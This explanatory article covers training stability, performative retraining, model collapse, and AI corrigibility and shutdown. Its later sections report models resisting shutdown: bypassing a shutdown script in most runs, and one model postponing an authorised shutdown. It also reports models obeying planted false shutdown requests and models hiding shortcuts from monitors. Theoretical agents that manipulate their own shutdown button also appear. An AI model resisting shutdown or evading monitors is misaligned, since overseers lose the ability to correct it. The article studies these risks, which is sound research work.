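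The layer's activations consist of 4,096 numbers, so penalising 20 features constrains at most 20 of 4,096 independent directions and leaves many others through which the model could become misaligned. A new search found another 20 features that could also induce and repair misalignment, with about 60 per cent of the average effect of the first set. When the researchers penalised a larger set of 100 features drawn from both searches, misalignment under long training was consistently lower.

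Widening the penalty by using a larger set tended to reduce how much the model learned of its training task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training. The model needs some of the directions that a narrow penalty leaves free in order to learn. A KL penalty leaves fewer free, which is one reason it interfered more with learning.

### Checking with other measurements

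Ustaomeroglu and Qu could see misalignment return because they measured it separately from the penalty. They used 44 test questions to select features and reported results on 29 others, graded by two separate models. At high coefficients, the penalty looked more effective on the selection questions than on the new ones, so testing on the selection questions alone would have overstated its benefit.

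Google's figures also drew on both reasoning, which suggested fewer shortcuts, and solutions, which suggested more. Developers can use such a disagreement to decide where to investigate, but it doesn't show which measurement is right.

Adding a second measurement to the penalty can help too. Suppose a check of the finished code catches a share q of all shortcuts, whether or not the model discloses them, and each one caught costs e. Shortcuts then change at the rate

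ṡ = b − c·d − e·q

If e·q is greater than b, shortcuts become less frequent even when the model discloses nothing. With b = 1 and e = 2, the check has to catch more than half of them (q > 0.5). But training now also rewards the model for making shortcuts harder to catch, so q may fall as d did.

Developers can avoid that pressure by keeping some measurements out of training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released many of OpenAI's tests of whether written reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehaviour, along with the scoring code. Such a score can reveal a broad loss of disclosure, but it could miss the rare statements that worry Redwood Research. It also loses some independence if developers repeatedly discard models that score badly, because this selects for models that do well on the test, whatever the reason.

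Another approach measures the pressures as well as the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for calculating which parts of reinforcement learning make a given trait more or less common. Applied to a run like Google's before silent shortcuts became common, it might separate the penalty's effect on disclosure from the task reward's effect on shortcuts.

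## Does regularisation keep a model stable when its outputs feed back into its inputs or training data?

Regularisation (penalties and other additions that restrain a model during training) can keep a model stable if it outweighs the feedback from the model's outputs. It usually also changes the behaviour the model settles into, so a stable model can still behave very differently from how its developers wanted.

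The curvature test assumes that the task loss stays the same while the model moves. Feedback breaks that assumption. If a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely, and the next model trains on the result. Each round of deploying the model, collecting data and retraining is one step of a map:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters after round t. An equilibrium is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Near it, one round multiplies a small displacement by the slope of G, so the equilibrium is stable if that slope lies between −1 and 1. Above 1 the model runs away in one direction, and below −1 it swings from side to side in growing steps. This can happen even if every round of training finds the exact minimum of a loss that curves upwards everywhere.

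### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition for retraining to converge. It uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when an example or the parameters move by one unit. It has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β of earlier sections.
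- γ, the strong convexity, is a curvature that the loss has at least everywhere.

Take two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd. Because the curvature is at least γ, the minima of those losses are at most βεd/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ, and retraining converges to a single equilibrium if

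ε < γ/β

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining has no guarantee of convergence if any of the three assumptions fails.

A squared penalty on the parameters, (k/2)θ², helps because it raises γ by k. It also raises the part of β that concerns the parameters, but the argument above needs only the part that concerns the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition using only the data part.

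Perdomo and colleagues show why curvature matters using the loss yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the data respond as y = εθ. This loss has no curvature, and repeated retraining makes θ jump between −1 and 1 for ever, however weak the feedback. Adding the squared penalty (k/2)θ² changes the update to θₜ₊₁ = −(ε/k)θₜ, which settles at zero if k is greater than ε.

They also simulated a lender that retrains its model on 18,357 loan applicants, who change details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. The lender's loss can be almost flat, so only the squared penalty guaranteed any curvature, and it set γ at about 0.054. With β at least 2, the theorem guarantees convergence only for sensitivities ε below about 0.027. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the sensitivity was small and failed to converge when it was large. A version that took one gradient step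 per round also converged at small sensitivities, although none of the values tested met its stricter condition. The condition ε < γ/β is tight only in the sense that, for any larger ε, retraining fails on some problem.

A stable model is also not always the best one. In an example where a forecast makes its own outcome more likely, Perdomo and colleagues calculate that retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), while the lowest loss is at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. Retraining finds the best forecast for the current data, but doesn't account for how a more extreme forecast would make the data easier to predict.

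### The centre of the penalty

Suppose that a model predicts how far a price will be from its usual level, and that traders act on the prediction. If the model predicts θ, the price is on average μ + 1.2θ away from that level. Perdomo and colleagues use a model of this form to prove that their condition is tight. With the loss ½(y − θ)², retraining sets the next prediction to the latest average:

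θₜ₊₁ = μ + 1.2θₜ

The equilibrium is at θ = −5μ, where the prediction is exactly right. But β and γ are both 1 and the sensitivity is 1.2, so each round multiplies an error by 1.2. An error of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 26 rounds. Einstein's universe has a similar feedback between its size and its gravity.

Now add the penalty (k/2)(θ − c)², centred on some value c. Retraining becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (μ + 1.2θₜ + kc)/(1 + k)

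with its equilibrium at (μ + kc)/(k − 0.2). The error is multiplied by 1.2/(1 + k) in each round, so the equilibrium is stable if k exceeds 0.2, wherever the centre is.

| Weight k | Centre | Equilibrium | Error multiplied each round by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −5μ | 1.20 | Unstable |
| 0.1 | 0 | −10μ | 1.09 | Unstable |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10μ | 0.92 | Stable |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25μ | 0.60 | Stable |
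| 0.3 | −5μ | −5μ | 0.92 | Stable |
| 0.3 | latest model | −5μ | 1.15 | Unstable |

A penalty of weight 0.3 centred on zero stabilises retraining, but the prediction settles at 10μ while the price averages 13μ from its usual level, so the prediction is permanently wrong by 3μ. The same penalty centred on −5μ holds the original equilibrium with no error. The system settles only if the penalty is strong enough, and where it settles depends largely on the centre. Strength also affects the position unless the centre is at −5μ. For example, a weight of 0.21 centred on zero is just enough for stability, but it puts the equilibrium at 100μ.

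Developers would have to know −5μ in advance to use it as the centre, and they cannot find it by plain retraining, which moves the model away from it. At a weight of 0.3, the equilibrium also shifts by three times any error in the centre. A weight of 1 reduces this factor to 1.25.

Centring the penalty on the latest model removes the need to know the equilibrium, but it does not stabilise this system. Each retraining multiplies the error by (1.2 + k)/(1 + k), which is above 1 for every k, so the penalty slows the error's growth without stopping it. The penalty would work if the data responded in the opposite direction, as −1.2θ. Plain retraining would then overshoot further each time, but a weight of 0.3 would change the factor from −1.2 to −0.69, so the error would shrink. Some developers regularly reset the reference model of a KL penalty, which may likewise damp overshooting but cannot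 be relied on to stop runaway growth.

Fixed data, meaning data that do not respond to the model, can replace the penalty. If a share a of the training examples always has average c, retraining gives exactly the same result as a penalty of weight a/(1 − a) centred on c. A penalty weight of 0.3 is equivalent to 23 per cent fixed data, and stability requires the fixed share to be more than a sixth. *Partially Performative Prediction* proves a general version of this, in which the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by 1 − α when a share α of the data is fixed.

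### Training on the model's own output

The output of generative models, which produce text or images, feeds back into training more directly. It spreads across the web, and developers collect it with other data to train the next model. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) works out how much real data keeps this loop stable.

One simple model has only a mean and a spread. In each round, it draws n samples from itself and fits a new mean and spread to them. Its expected spread shrinks towards zero, which researchers call model collapse. In one dimension, the expected spread halves in about 275 rounds if n is 100 and in about 2,770 if n is 1,000.

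This failure differs from Einstein's. With unlimited samples, the model would reproduce itself exactly, whatever its mean and spread. Every model would therefore be an equilibrium with no restoring force, like the book on the table in an earlier section. When samples are limited, sampling errors add up because nothing corrects them.

Real data supply the restoring force. Suppose that each round trains on all the real examples plus s synthetic ones for every real one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the best model the network can represent is a stable equilibrium if

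s(1 + q) < 1/2

provided that training starts close enough to it. Here q is zero if that model matches the real data perfectly, and it grows with the mismatch. Even a perfect model therefore needs more than two real examples for each synthetic one to meet the condition.

The condition is probably too strict. When a model learns only a mean, each round multiplies the error by s/(1 + s), which is below 1 for any s, so with unlimited samples the error shrinks even if only a small share of the data is real. Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary in general, but they prove that, with limited samples, the model stays near the equilibrium with high probability. If each round multiplies old errors by ρ, the errors of successive rounds add up to roughly 1/(1 − ρ) times the error of one round, which is 1.5 times for ρ = 1/3 and ten times for ρ = 0.9.

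They then repeatedly fine-tuned image generators on 50,000 small photographs or 70,000 faces, mixed with the generators' own output. Quality deteriorated in every case when they trained only on synthetic images. With all the real images included, a leading generator stayed stable on the photographs even when s was 1. On the faces it was stable only when s was below about 0.5, though sample faces from an equal mix still looked about as good as those from real data alone. Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from experiments that the loop needs fresh real data, but these runs reused the same real images in every round, and their results suggest that keeping enough of the old data can also keep it stable.

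### When people choose what the model learns from

People usually select which outputs to keep, publish or reward, and Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add this step in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. In each round, the model generates K candidates and a person picks one, usually one with a high reward. The next model takes a share α of its training data from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data or the original model's output, and the rest from the chosen outputs.

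Without a reference, the model converges to only the outputs with the highest reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small error in the reward can then change the result completely if other outputs have nearly the same reward. For example, if answer A earns 0.02 more than answer B, the model ends up giving only A, but an error that reverses the gap would make it give only B.

With a reference, they prove that the loop converges from any starting point if

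α > (K − 1)/K

The factor per round is at most ρ = K(1 − α), where K is the number of candidates and α is the reference share. ρ is below 1 only when the reference share is above 50 per cent for two candidates, or above 90 per cent for ten. In that case, a reward error of at most η shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)). For two candidates and η = 0.1, this limit is 2.5 percentage points at a reference share of 75 per cent and 22.5 points at 55 per cent.

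A calculation with two answers and two candidates shows the effect of the reference share. The reference gives each answer a probability of one half, and the table shows how often the model gives answer A once that frequency stops changing.

| Reference share | A better by 0.02 | B better by 0.02 | A better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 70.6% | 29.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 93.2% |
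| 75% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 56.2% |

A reference share of 10 per cent removes nearly all the sensitivity to a tiny error and still lets the model learn a strong preference. At 75 per cent, where the theorem applies, the model barely learns even the strong preference. Any positive share makes the equilibrium stable in this example, so the theorem requires far more reference data than necessary. Zhao and colleagues say that convergence below their threshold is an open question. They also prove that, with infinitely many candidates, a much smaller share can be enough. If the original model serves as the reference and already gives the best outputs some probability, any positive share is enough under their other assumptions. The rising threshold for finite K may therefore result from the method of proof.

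### Penalties and built-in constraints in world models

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. To predict further ahead, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The weights do not change during this process, so the model applies the same function to each predicted state.

Small errors in a learned rule can have large effects over many steps. Suppose the true rule multiplies a state by 0.999 and adds enough noise to keep its variance at 1. If the model learns 0.9995 instead, the long-run variance doubles. If it learns 1.001, an initial displacement grows by a factor of about 10⁴³ in 100,000 steps. Neither error changes a one-step prediction much.

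Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, compare penalties with a model whose long-run distribution is fixed by construction. In one dimension, the core of their model is the rule

new z = c·z + √(1 − c²)·noise

where z is the internal state and the noise has variance 1. If z has variance 1, the new variance is c² + (1 − c²) = 1, whatever value of c the training chooses. Any excess variance shrinks by a factor of c² per step, and the design keeps c below 0.999. The full model also mixes states and actions by rotations, which preserve the distribution as well. Another network, the decoder, turns the internal state into an image. Training still has to make the decoded images match real ones, since the construction fixes only the distribution of z.

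Six designs were trained on images from 12 simulated control tasks, three times each, and the resulting models were run for 100,000 steps. A run failed if its numbers became infinite or the internal state grew beyond a set limit. The table includes the built-in design, an ordinary model with Gaussian noise, and two versions of the ordinary model with a penalty.

| Design | Runs surviving 100,000 steps | Error after ten steps |
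|---|---|---|
| Built-in long-run distribution | 100% | 0.127 |
| Ordinary model, no penalty | 51% | 0.071 |
| Penalty on errors over several steps | 34% | 0.169 |
| Penalty on the long-run distribution | 44% | 0.112 |

Neither penalty improved survival, but Du and Chen tested each at only one fixed weight and did not search for the best one. The built-in design also benefits from a default setting that replaces the whole state with a fresh draw about once in 1,000 steps. Without these replacements, every run still survived in the four tasks where they tried it.

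A model can survive without being accurate or useful. The ordinary model predicted better than the built-in design over ten steps, and DreamerV3, an established world model, did much better still, with an error of 0.0024 on four tasks against 0.121 for the built-in design. DreamerV3 also kept every run for 1,000 steps, though Du and Chen did not measure it at 100,000. A planner failed in 19 of 36 cases when it used the built-in design to choose actions, and in 14 when it used the ordinary model.

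A second experiment varied the penalty weights on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The table shows the share of runs that lasted 100,000 steps.

| Penalty | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors over several steps | 14% | 100% | 96% |
| Sensitivity to small changes in state | 0.003% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Long-run distribution | 0% | 100% | 44% |

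Only two of the nine settings kept every run stable, and raising the weight further left fewer runs stable. One of the two, a penalty on the long-run distribution with a weight of 0.1, brought the simulated states to a distance of 0.106 from the data, compared with 0.213 for the built-in design. A well-chosen penalty can therefore match the data better than a constraint that guarantees stability.

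How reliably it does so is unclear, because each setting in the table comes from a single training run. The only penalty Du and Chen repeated was the one on errors over several steps, at a weight of 1, and the share of runs that survived ranged from 31 to nearly 100 per cent across three repetitions. With the built-in design, every run survived in all three repetitions. The design's fidelity can also improve. In a longer experiment, putting more emphasis on matching the overall distribution of the data cut its distance to that distribution from 0.107 to 0.016, but somewhat worsened its combined fit to pairs of successive states.

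The built-in design assumes that the long-run distribution of the data does not change. Du and Chen tested this assumption by gradually changing one constant of the Lorenz system while they recorded the training data. The model's distribution stayed fixed, and its distance from the data reached 0.841 after 1,000 steps. The unconstrained model could not follow the change either, and its values eventually became infinite.

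## Would an AI system designed to accept correction continue to accept it?

No known design guarantees that an AI system would continue to accept correction. One proposal removes the system's reasons to resist correction but gives it no reason to stay correctable. Another provides such a reason, but that reason weakens as the system grows more confident. Researchers also disagree about whether a system that accepts correction imperfectly would help its developers repair the remaining flaws.

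Safety behaviour that comes from training has no restoring force once training stops, so the hope is that the system itself will supply one. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such a system must at least let its developers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It must also repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they are broken, and ensure that any new system it builds is corrigible too.

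An agent that pursues a goal may lack the disposition to accept correction. Soares and colleagues study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that scores outcomes. Suppose that an agent's utility is the number of parcels it delivers. It would deliver 100 a day if left running and none if switched off. If its developers gave it a new goal of handling parcels carefully, it might deliver 60. By its present goal, preventing either intervention scores higher than allowing it. The agent needs no survival instinct to resist, and knowing that its developers had meant to give it a different goal would not change the calculation.

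In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the conclusion depends on what else the agent values. If its goals include respect for human wishes, staying switched on may serve one goal but damage another, and the argument does not establish which goal would outweigh the other.

Developers might add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still have its original incentive to do these things, and so a reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for such methods, and they compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

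### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but doing either reduces the value of the task to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

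| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

With a reward of 4, the agent resists shutdown, and with 16 it tries to cause it. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the loss from manipulation falls to only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. A fixed reward also fails when circumstances change. If good luck raises the task's value to 50, a reward of 10 is far too small.

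Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, had proposed a reward that adjusts itself, under the name of utility indifference. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its task utility. If someone does, it receives a separate shutdown utility plus a correcting term:

f(a) = E[task utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E is expected value. The term makes the two cases equally valuable for every a. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this term shuts down when someone presses the button, and that beforehand it would not accept even the smallest loss to change the chance of a press.

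The same proof shows that the agent would not accept even the smallest loss of task value to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that stops the machines when the button is pressed takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the value of the task by 0.01. Without such software, the machines would keep running after a press, an outcome with a shutdown utility of −1,000.

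| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correcting term | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total if someone presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The correcting term fully offsets the loss of 1,000, so the agent chooses the machines that ignore the button. If the safe software took no longer to write, the two options would tie. Like Einstein's balance, this tie has no restoring force, although here a small displacement does not grow by itself. The slightest disadvantage to the safe option makes the agent reject it, however much harm the other option would do. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the AI to want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

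Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, finds the same brittleness in a simple version of indifference where the agent can avoid the situation in which its shutdown button works. The agent stays in that situation, where people can shut it down, if leaving would make it slightly worse off. But it leaves if it would gain even slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's hardware. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at all times would not help, because its choice would then often be undefined. A human could break the ties, but the agent would have to ask about every choice that affected shutdown, which would remove most of the benefit of its autonomy.

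Soares and colleagues also object that the agent can gain by pressing the button itself, because before any press it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose that it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it simply watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the task utility without a press is 10. The correcting term gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The device therefore doubles the agent's expected utility without affecting the coin. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

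They think calculating the expected values differently might fix this second fault, but they consider the lack of a motive to build correctable successors harder to solve. Ordering the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what could make it use enormous resources checking that it could still shut down. Shutdown is also hard to define, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped all its machinery at once.

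More recently, researchers have tried to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to choose each possible game length with equal probability and to collect as many coins as possible within each length. The agents came close to the best possible result on both evenness, measured by entropy, and coin collection. But if a short game offers one coin and a long game 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, when it could have had 100 by always choosing the long game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for agents that look at most one step ahead, which are often corrigible but perform worse.

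### A reason to defer

Indifference treats a press of the button as an event with no meaning, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats it as evidence about what the human wants. In the paper, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human and has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

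A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, and it is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could have either sign, waiting is strictly better. The incentive to wait is the gain over the best alternative. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ (zero or above) and standard deviation s, the incentive is

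Δ = s·φ(μ/s) − μ·Φ(−μ/s)

where φ(μ/s) is the height of the standard bell curve at μ/s and Φ(−μ/s) is the probability that U is negative.

| Mean of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40s |
| s | 16% | 0.083s |
| 2s | 2.3% | 0.0085s |
| 3s | 0.13% | 0.0004s |

Unlike indifference, this gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch even when doing so lowers its utility somewhat. But the reason weakens as the robot learns. If the mean stays at 1 while s falls from 1 to one half, the incentive drops from 0.083 to 0.0042. If keeping the switch lowers utility by 0.01, the robot keeps it when s is 1 and disables it when s is one half.

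Whether a robot should defer to a human also depends on how often the human makes mistakes. Suppose that the robot's action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1 on average and waiting for the human's decision is worth p − e, so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

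*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to arbitrary beliefs and calls the assumption of a normal distribution typically unrealistic, so the figures in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts.

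Developers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. This problem gets worse as the number of available actions grows. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

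Thorstad uses a similar idea against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers staying on to being off will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He argues that an agent that cares about human wishes should change its preference when it receives an urgent request to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful.

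Carey shows how much an agent's acceptance of correction depends on interpreting the evidence correctly. In one of his games, an agent can take a safe path worth 1 or another path worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the second path is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the agent calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, so it takes the second path whatever the human recommends and ignores a later instruction to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in one case in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs everything the human can gain in the other cases.

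The agent is uncertain about θ but certain about the formula, which contains the error. The agent keeps deferring only if its uncertainty covers whatever its developers got wrong. Carey argues that covering everything that could matter is impractical, and that developers want a shutdown button for the mistakes they did not foresee. Hard-coding the agent to obey the button raises the human's average result to 0.9, but only until the agent finds a route on which the button does not work.

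### Would a small flaw shrink or grow?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that correctability can reinforce itself. In a passage quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025), he observes that an agent that only roughly understands its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would want it to understand them better. A corrigible agent would therefore help to build successors closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction. Within that range, developers' small mistakes would tend to be corrected instead of growing.

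In this account, the agent's wish to be corrected acts as the restoring force. Christiano does not extend the claim to an agent that accepts correction only as a means to its long-term goals. If those goals differ slightly from the overseer's, he expects the agent and the overseer to become adversaries, much as in Carey's example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both helped write the 2015 paper, take the opposite view in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a developer's safeguards are obstacles too. They also expect training to produce imperfect substitutes for corrigibility that look right in tests but fail as the system becomes more capable. A developer who wants a system to be both very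 capable and very corrigible would probably lose at least one of these properties.

If Christiano is right, a system with a slightly wrong goal will report the problem, accept the repair, and have a smaller flaw in the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect such a system to protect the wrong goal, and to get better at doing so as its abilities grow.

Gillen expects something in between. Developers can repair the flaws they see, but some flaws will appear only when conditions change, for example after an AI has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. He compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake, which can reveal leaks but not whether the hull will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, tests can reveal 90 of them, and each round of repair removes half of the visible ones that remain. After seven rounds, less than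 one visible flaw remains on average, so the system looks almost perfect in tests, but all ten hidden flaws are still there. Training against a visible flaw may also teach the system to pass the test while leaving the cause in place.

Gillen considers this route to a corrigible superhuman AI "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this estimate on his own attempts to list flaws that tests would miss, which he acknowledges is hard to do without bias. Readers of his essay suggested that a system might notice a flaw gradually and report it before the flaw took over, just as people often lose their religious faith in stages. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen.

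Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would aim to give its human overseer more power to correct it, without manipulating that person. If it also wanted to cure cancer, it would have a reason to resist any correction that slowed its research. Gillen objects that Harms's AI might not regard its own reasoning as flawed. On this view, only the overseer's wishes would stop it from redesigning its successor, so it would have an incentive to let the overseer make certain mistakes.

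Harms has since found a serious fault in his mathematical definition of empowerment. An agent could maximise empowerment, as he defined it, by ruining the world for the people it was meant to serve. He still favours making corrigibility the only goal, but now thinks the image of a basin leaves out a difficulty. A small change to a system's parameters can greatly change its corrigibility, and making a system slightly more corrigible might require an entirely new design.

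### Tests on current models

Recent experiments measure how often current systems accept shutdown, which is only part of corrigibility. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions made shutdown the highest priority. A Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions.

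*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of tests on the three collections of recordings. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on any one collection, at 11.7 per cent.

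Some models refused even after confirming the signature. In one case Kimi K3 postponed an authorised shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. This resembles the theoretical case in which a small loss is enough to change the choice, although Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

Without signatures, non-compliance on one collection rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The researchers also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none. A model can therefore score well on shutdown tests because it obeys shutdown requests regardless of who sent them.

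None of these tests followed a system through repeated changes to itself. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Across 54 experiments, the models kept stating a shared core of values, including honesty and curiosity, even after more than 100 changes in the longest run. Both Claude models eventually decided in every run that their prompt needed no more changes, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs.

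A model could stop accepting correction even if its statements stayed stable, and the models' weights never changed. Each run also began with an empty prompt, so there was no flaw to repair. Testing Christiano's prediction would require a system with a small, known reluctance to accept correction, and several generations of successors it had helped design.
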